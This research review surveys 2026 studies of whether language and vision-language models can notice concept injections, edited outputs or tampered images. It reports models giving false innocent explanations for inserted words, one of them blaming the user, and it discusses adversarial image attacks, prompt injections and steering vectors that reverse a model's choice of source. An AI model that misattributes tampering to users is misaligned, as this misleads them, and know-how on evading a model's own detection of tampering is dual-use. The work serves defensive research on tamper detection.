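Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, but one model had only 50 trials and the other only 30. With 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%. The models named the right concept much less often. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald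 conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Such a warning would still be useful to someone checking for tampering.

### The push towards "yes"

An injected vector might make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" before it answered. On the detection question, a strong injection at the first layer moved the gap 3.19 points towards "YES", which corresponded to an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection moved it 3.22 points on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the push towards "yes" explained all the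 apparent detection.

The 97.3% was also measured relative to the model's usual preference for "NO", which was 3.96 points. After a shift of 3.19, the model would on average still have answered "NO".

The same problem can affect tests with images. Suppose researchers show a model 500 altered and 500 clean images and ask whether each has been altered, with these invented results:

| Model's answer | Altered images | Clean images |
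|---|---|---|
| "Yes, altered" | 400 (80%) | 375 (75%) |
| "No" | 100 (20%) | 125 (25%) |

The 80% is misleading on its own, because only 51.6% of the 775 images that received a "yes" are altered, compared with 50% of all the images. The AUROC is 0.525, barely above chance.

Hahami and colleagues' objection doesn't explain the Claude results, because Lindsey found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But unrelated questions may be too easy a control. Lederman and Mahowald therefore used control questions that kept most of the wording about injection but asked about something else. At one of the settings where detection worked well, in 29% of coherent trials Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported real injections more often than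 that, so it did detect some of them, but far fewer than the raw rate suggests.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models frequently reported this as an injection, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models detect anomalies in general rather than interference with their activations. A general anomaly detector might be more useful for altered images, because the alteration is in the input, but it would probably also react to strange images that nobody had altered.

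### Finding the disturbed sentence

A general bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify where a change occurred. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept while it processed one of them, and asked which one. It chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This worked only for injections in the early layers, and accuracy fell to chance for injections about a third of the way through the model.

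They traced this pattern in a version with five sentences. After an early injection, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most strongly towards the disturbed sentence. The model needed many more layers to turn this information into an answer, while the disturbance gradually faded. A late injection left too few layers to produce an answer from it.

Locating a disturbed sentence may be easier than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to find the disturbed sentence among nine from the activations of OLMo 3 32B. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time. Before the model had any training, the probe scored 37.2%, which is above chance,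 so a network with random weights already carries some information about the location. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that a model can report on other parts of its processing. A model that fails may still carry the information, just as its answer probability can reveal errors that its stated confidence doesn't.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce reports of interference. They marked ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Including "none" makes it possible to measure false alarms.

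| Model | Right position, injected trials | "None", clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions and include only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. On clean trials, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in order, but only 13% when they were shuffled digits.

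The researchers then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in one run with those from another. They found 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one position and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5%. When the gate outputs came from a clean run, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads carried the location.

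A "no" can therefore hide information that the model has. According to Zou and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found two stages, in which early features suppress later ones that otherwise produce a default "no".

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located poorly. The two groups differed somewhat in how much they changed the activations, but more in how closely those changes matched what the gate heads respond to. A model could therefore fail to report a large disturbance if its direction is not one the gate heads respond to.

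### What the model saw and what researchers planted

These experiments all used only text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) extended concept injection to six VLMs. It tests for something similar to what psychologists call reality monitoring, a person's ability to distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. The researchers tell the model in the prompt that they may inject a thought, and that this thought is separate from the image. The model then fills in three fields: the main object it sees, whether there was an injection, and the injected concept.

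The researchers scaled each injection to the activation it changed:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

v has length 1, so α = 0.2 adds a vector one-fifth as long as the original activation. An answer was fully correct if it reported the injection, named the concept as a thought and didn't list it as visible. The table shows results with a blank grey image, except for the false alarms, nearly all of which came from pictures of objects.

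| Model | Injection reported | Fully correct | Concept reported as seen | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% | 1 of 151 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 51 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 of 151 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0 of 151 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 150 of 151 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 6.7% | 48.7% | 28 of 151 |

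Gemma's result holds up well against simpler explanations. It gave three false alarms in a larger set of 972 trials without an injection. Injection did not make it answer "yes" to any of 100 factual questions whose correct answer was "no". Gemma named the injected concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts and in 3.3% when asked only for the first word that came to mind, with both scored by the same strict word match. No other model beat the first-word baseline, although LLaVA couldn't be compared because it didn't follow the baseline prompt. InternVL reported an injection for every picture of an object, often naming something associated with the object, such as "ripe" for an apple.

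Even Gemma often confused the two sources. Doubling the injection strength to 0.4 raised the share of trials in which it reported the concept as visible from 22.7% to 51%. Showing it a picture of an unrelated object cut fully correct answers from 34.7% to 2.7%, and real photographs had a similar effect. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. Removing the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image reduced fully correct answers to 10%, and asking about the injection before asking what the model saw reduced them to zero. With another wording, Gemma reported an injection for 93% of object pictures when there had been none.

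Two further experiments help explain the missing reports. Under the prompt that asked about the injection first, the researchers added a vector in a later layer that pushes the model towards reporting an injection. Fully correct answers rose from zero to 38.7%, so the model still had the information but hadn't reported it. Under another prompt, the same vector produced more "yes" answers, but Gemma still listed the concept as something it saw. The researchers also replaced the internal representation of a real picture with that of the grey image partway through the model. Making the replacement by layer 15 of 62 restored the correct reports, but making it from layer 25 onwards didn't. The picture therefore interferes with reporting fairly early in processing.

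The tests most relevant to altered images disturb the part of the model that processes the picture. The table shows selected settings for Gemma with the grey image.

| Where the researchers added the vector | Vector | Strength | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Visual concept | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | Visual concept | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% |
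| Image tokens, layer 21 | Visual concept | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Random direction | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |

Gemma could report that something was wrong when the disturbance was meaningless noise, but when the concept of pizza was planted, it described a pizza instead of reporting a disturbance. The noise was four times as strong as the concept in the same layer, so strength may explain part of the difference. Injecting random directions inside the image encoder produced no reports of an injection.

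The planted concepts also affected ordinary captions, even when the prompt didn't mention injection. For each of 108 real photographs, the researchers chose an object that was absent and injected the concept of that object into the image tokens. Gemma then mentioned the object in 87% of captions. But when asked directly whether the object was in the picture, it said yes only 12 to 19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection. This suggests a simple consistency test, in which the model is asked whether each object in its caption is in the picture. The researchers did not try this, and it might not work when the disturbance comes from the pixels.

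### Information from the image or from the text

A model might also lose track of which part of its input a piece of information came from. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 VLMs a photograph with a caption describing a different scene, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Among answers that match one of the two sources, their selectivity score is the share from the requested source minus the share from the other. A score of 0.8 means 90% of these answers came from the requested source.

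Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were almost perfect at telling the sources apart, while several smaller models often mixed them up. Many VLMs receive special tokens marking where an image starts and ends, and the prompt labels the caption with the word "Caption:". When the researchers removed or swapped these markers, three of the better models could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. Qwen depended heavily on the label when the question called the text a "document", but hardly at all when the question used the word "text". A service that supplies both the page images and the extracted text of a PDF should therefore probably label each one clearly.

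Knowing the source would help a model detect tampering only if the sources disagree. It might help a model report that a sentence appears in a PDF's text layer but not on the page. It wouldn't expose a "pear" note on an apple, because both the note and the apple are in the image. The task told the models which source to use, and didn't test whether they would mention the conflict unprompted.

Hua and colleagues could also reverse the models' choice of source by adding trained vectors to the markers or to the image and caption tokens. An attacker who controls only the pixels can change the image tokens but not the markers. It is unknown whether a small perturbation could cause the same reversal.

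### Edits to a model's own answer

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models comment on tampering without being asked. While a model answered a simple factual question, software replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the model continued. The test covered 19 open models, with 10,100 trials each. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote.

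Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46% of answers, depending on the model, but they said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all answers. Most answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. When models explained the word, they usually gave an innocent but false reason, such as a typo or a joke. After the software inserted "doormat" into an answer about the English alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B suggested that the user had made a mistake, which could lead the user to look for the problem in the wrong place.

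Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −log p for each token the model produces. Over the eight tokens after each replacement, average surprisal rose for all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54, which makes a typical token about 1.1 to 1.7 times less probable. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, mentioned the odd word in only 13% of its answers. Cetoli interprets this as a gap between what models register internally and what their answers mention. But any strange word makes the following text harder to predict, so higher surprisal doesn't show that a model has identified tampering.

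### How far the results apply to altered images

In most concept injection experiments, researchers change activations partway through the model and leave the input intact. The input still indicates roughly what the later activations should be, so the model could in principle detect a mismatch. An image attack changes the input itself. If altered pixels make a cat look like a truck to the encoder, the truck-like activations are the normal result of processing that image. The model never computes the activations that the original photograph would have produced, so it may have nothing to compare the truck-like ones with.

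A model could still look for tampering by comparing the image with what images are usually like. An outside classifier can detect an attack from attention patterns, so at least some perturbations leave a trace. A perturbation might also change some parts of the picture more than others, creating an inconsistency such as a truck that appears to be asleep on a sofa. Gemma has reported random noise in its image tokens, so a VLM can sometimes report a disturbance there.

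But that noise was strong, and the prompt had told Gemma that interference was possible. The injections into the image encoder more closely resemble an attacked image, and Gemma reported none of them. A successful attack usually makes the model see something specific, and Gemma described that kind of disturbance as part of the picture. The comparison is still loose, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not measure whether pixel perturbations change activations by similar amounts or in similar directions.

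These experiments are less relevant to typographic attacks, readable prompt injections and forged receipts. The model may process those images normally, so it might miss the tampering even if it could report disturbed activations perfectly.

Researchers could directly test whether a VLM detects perturbations by showing it attacked images, the same images with random noise of equal size instead, and untouched images, including some strange ones. They would ask whether each image had been tampered with and compare how often the model answered "yes". If the rates were the same for attacked and noisy images, the model would only be detecting noise, which phone cameras also produce in poor light.
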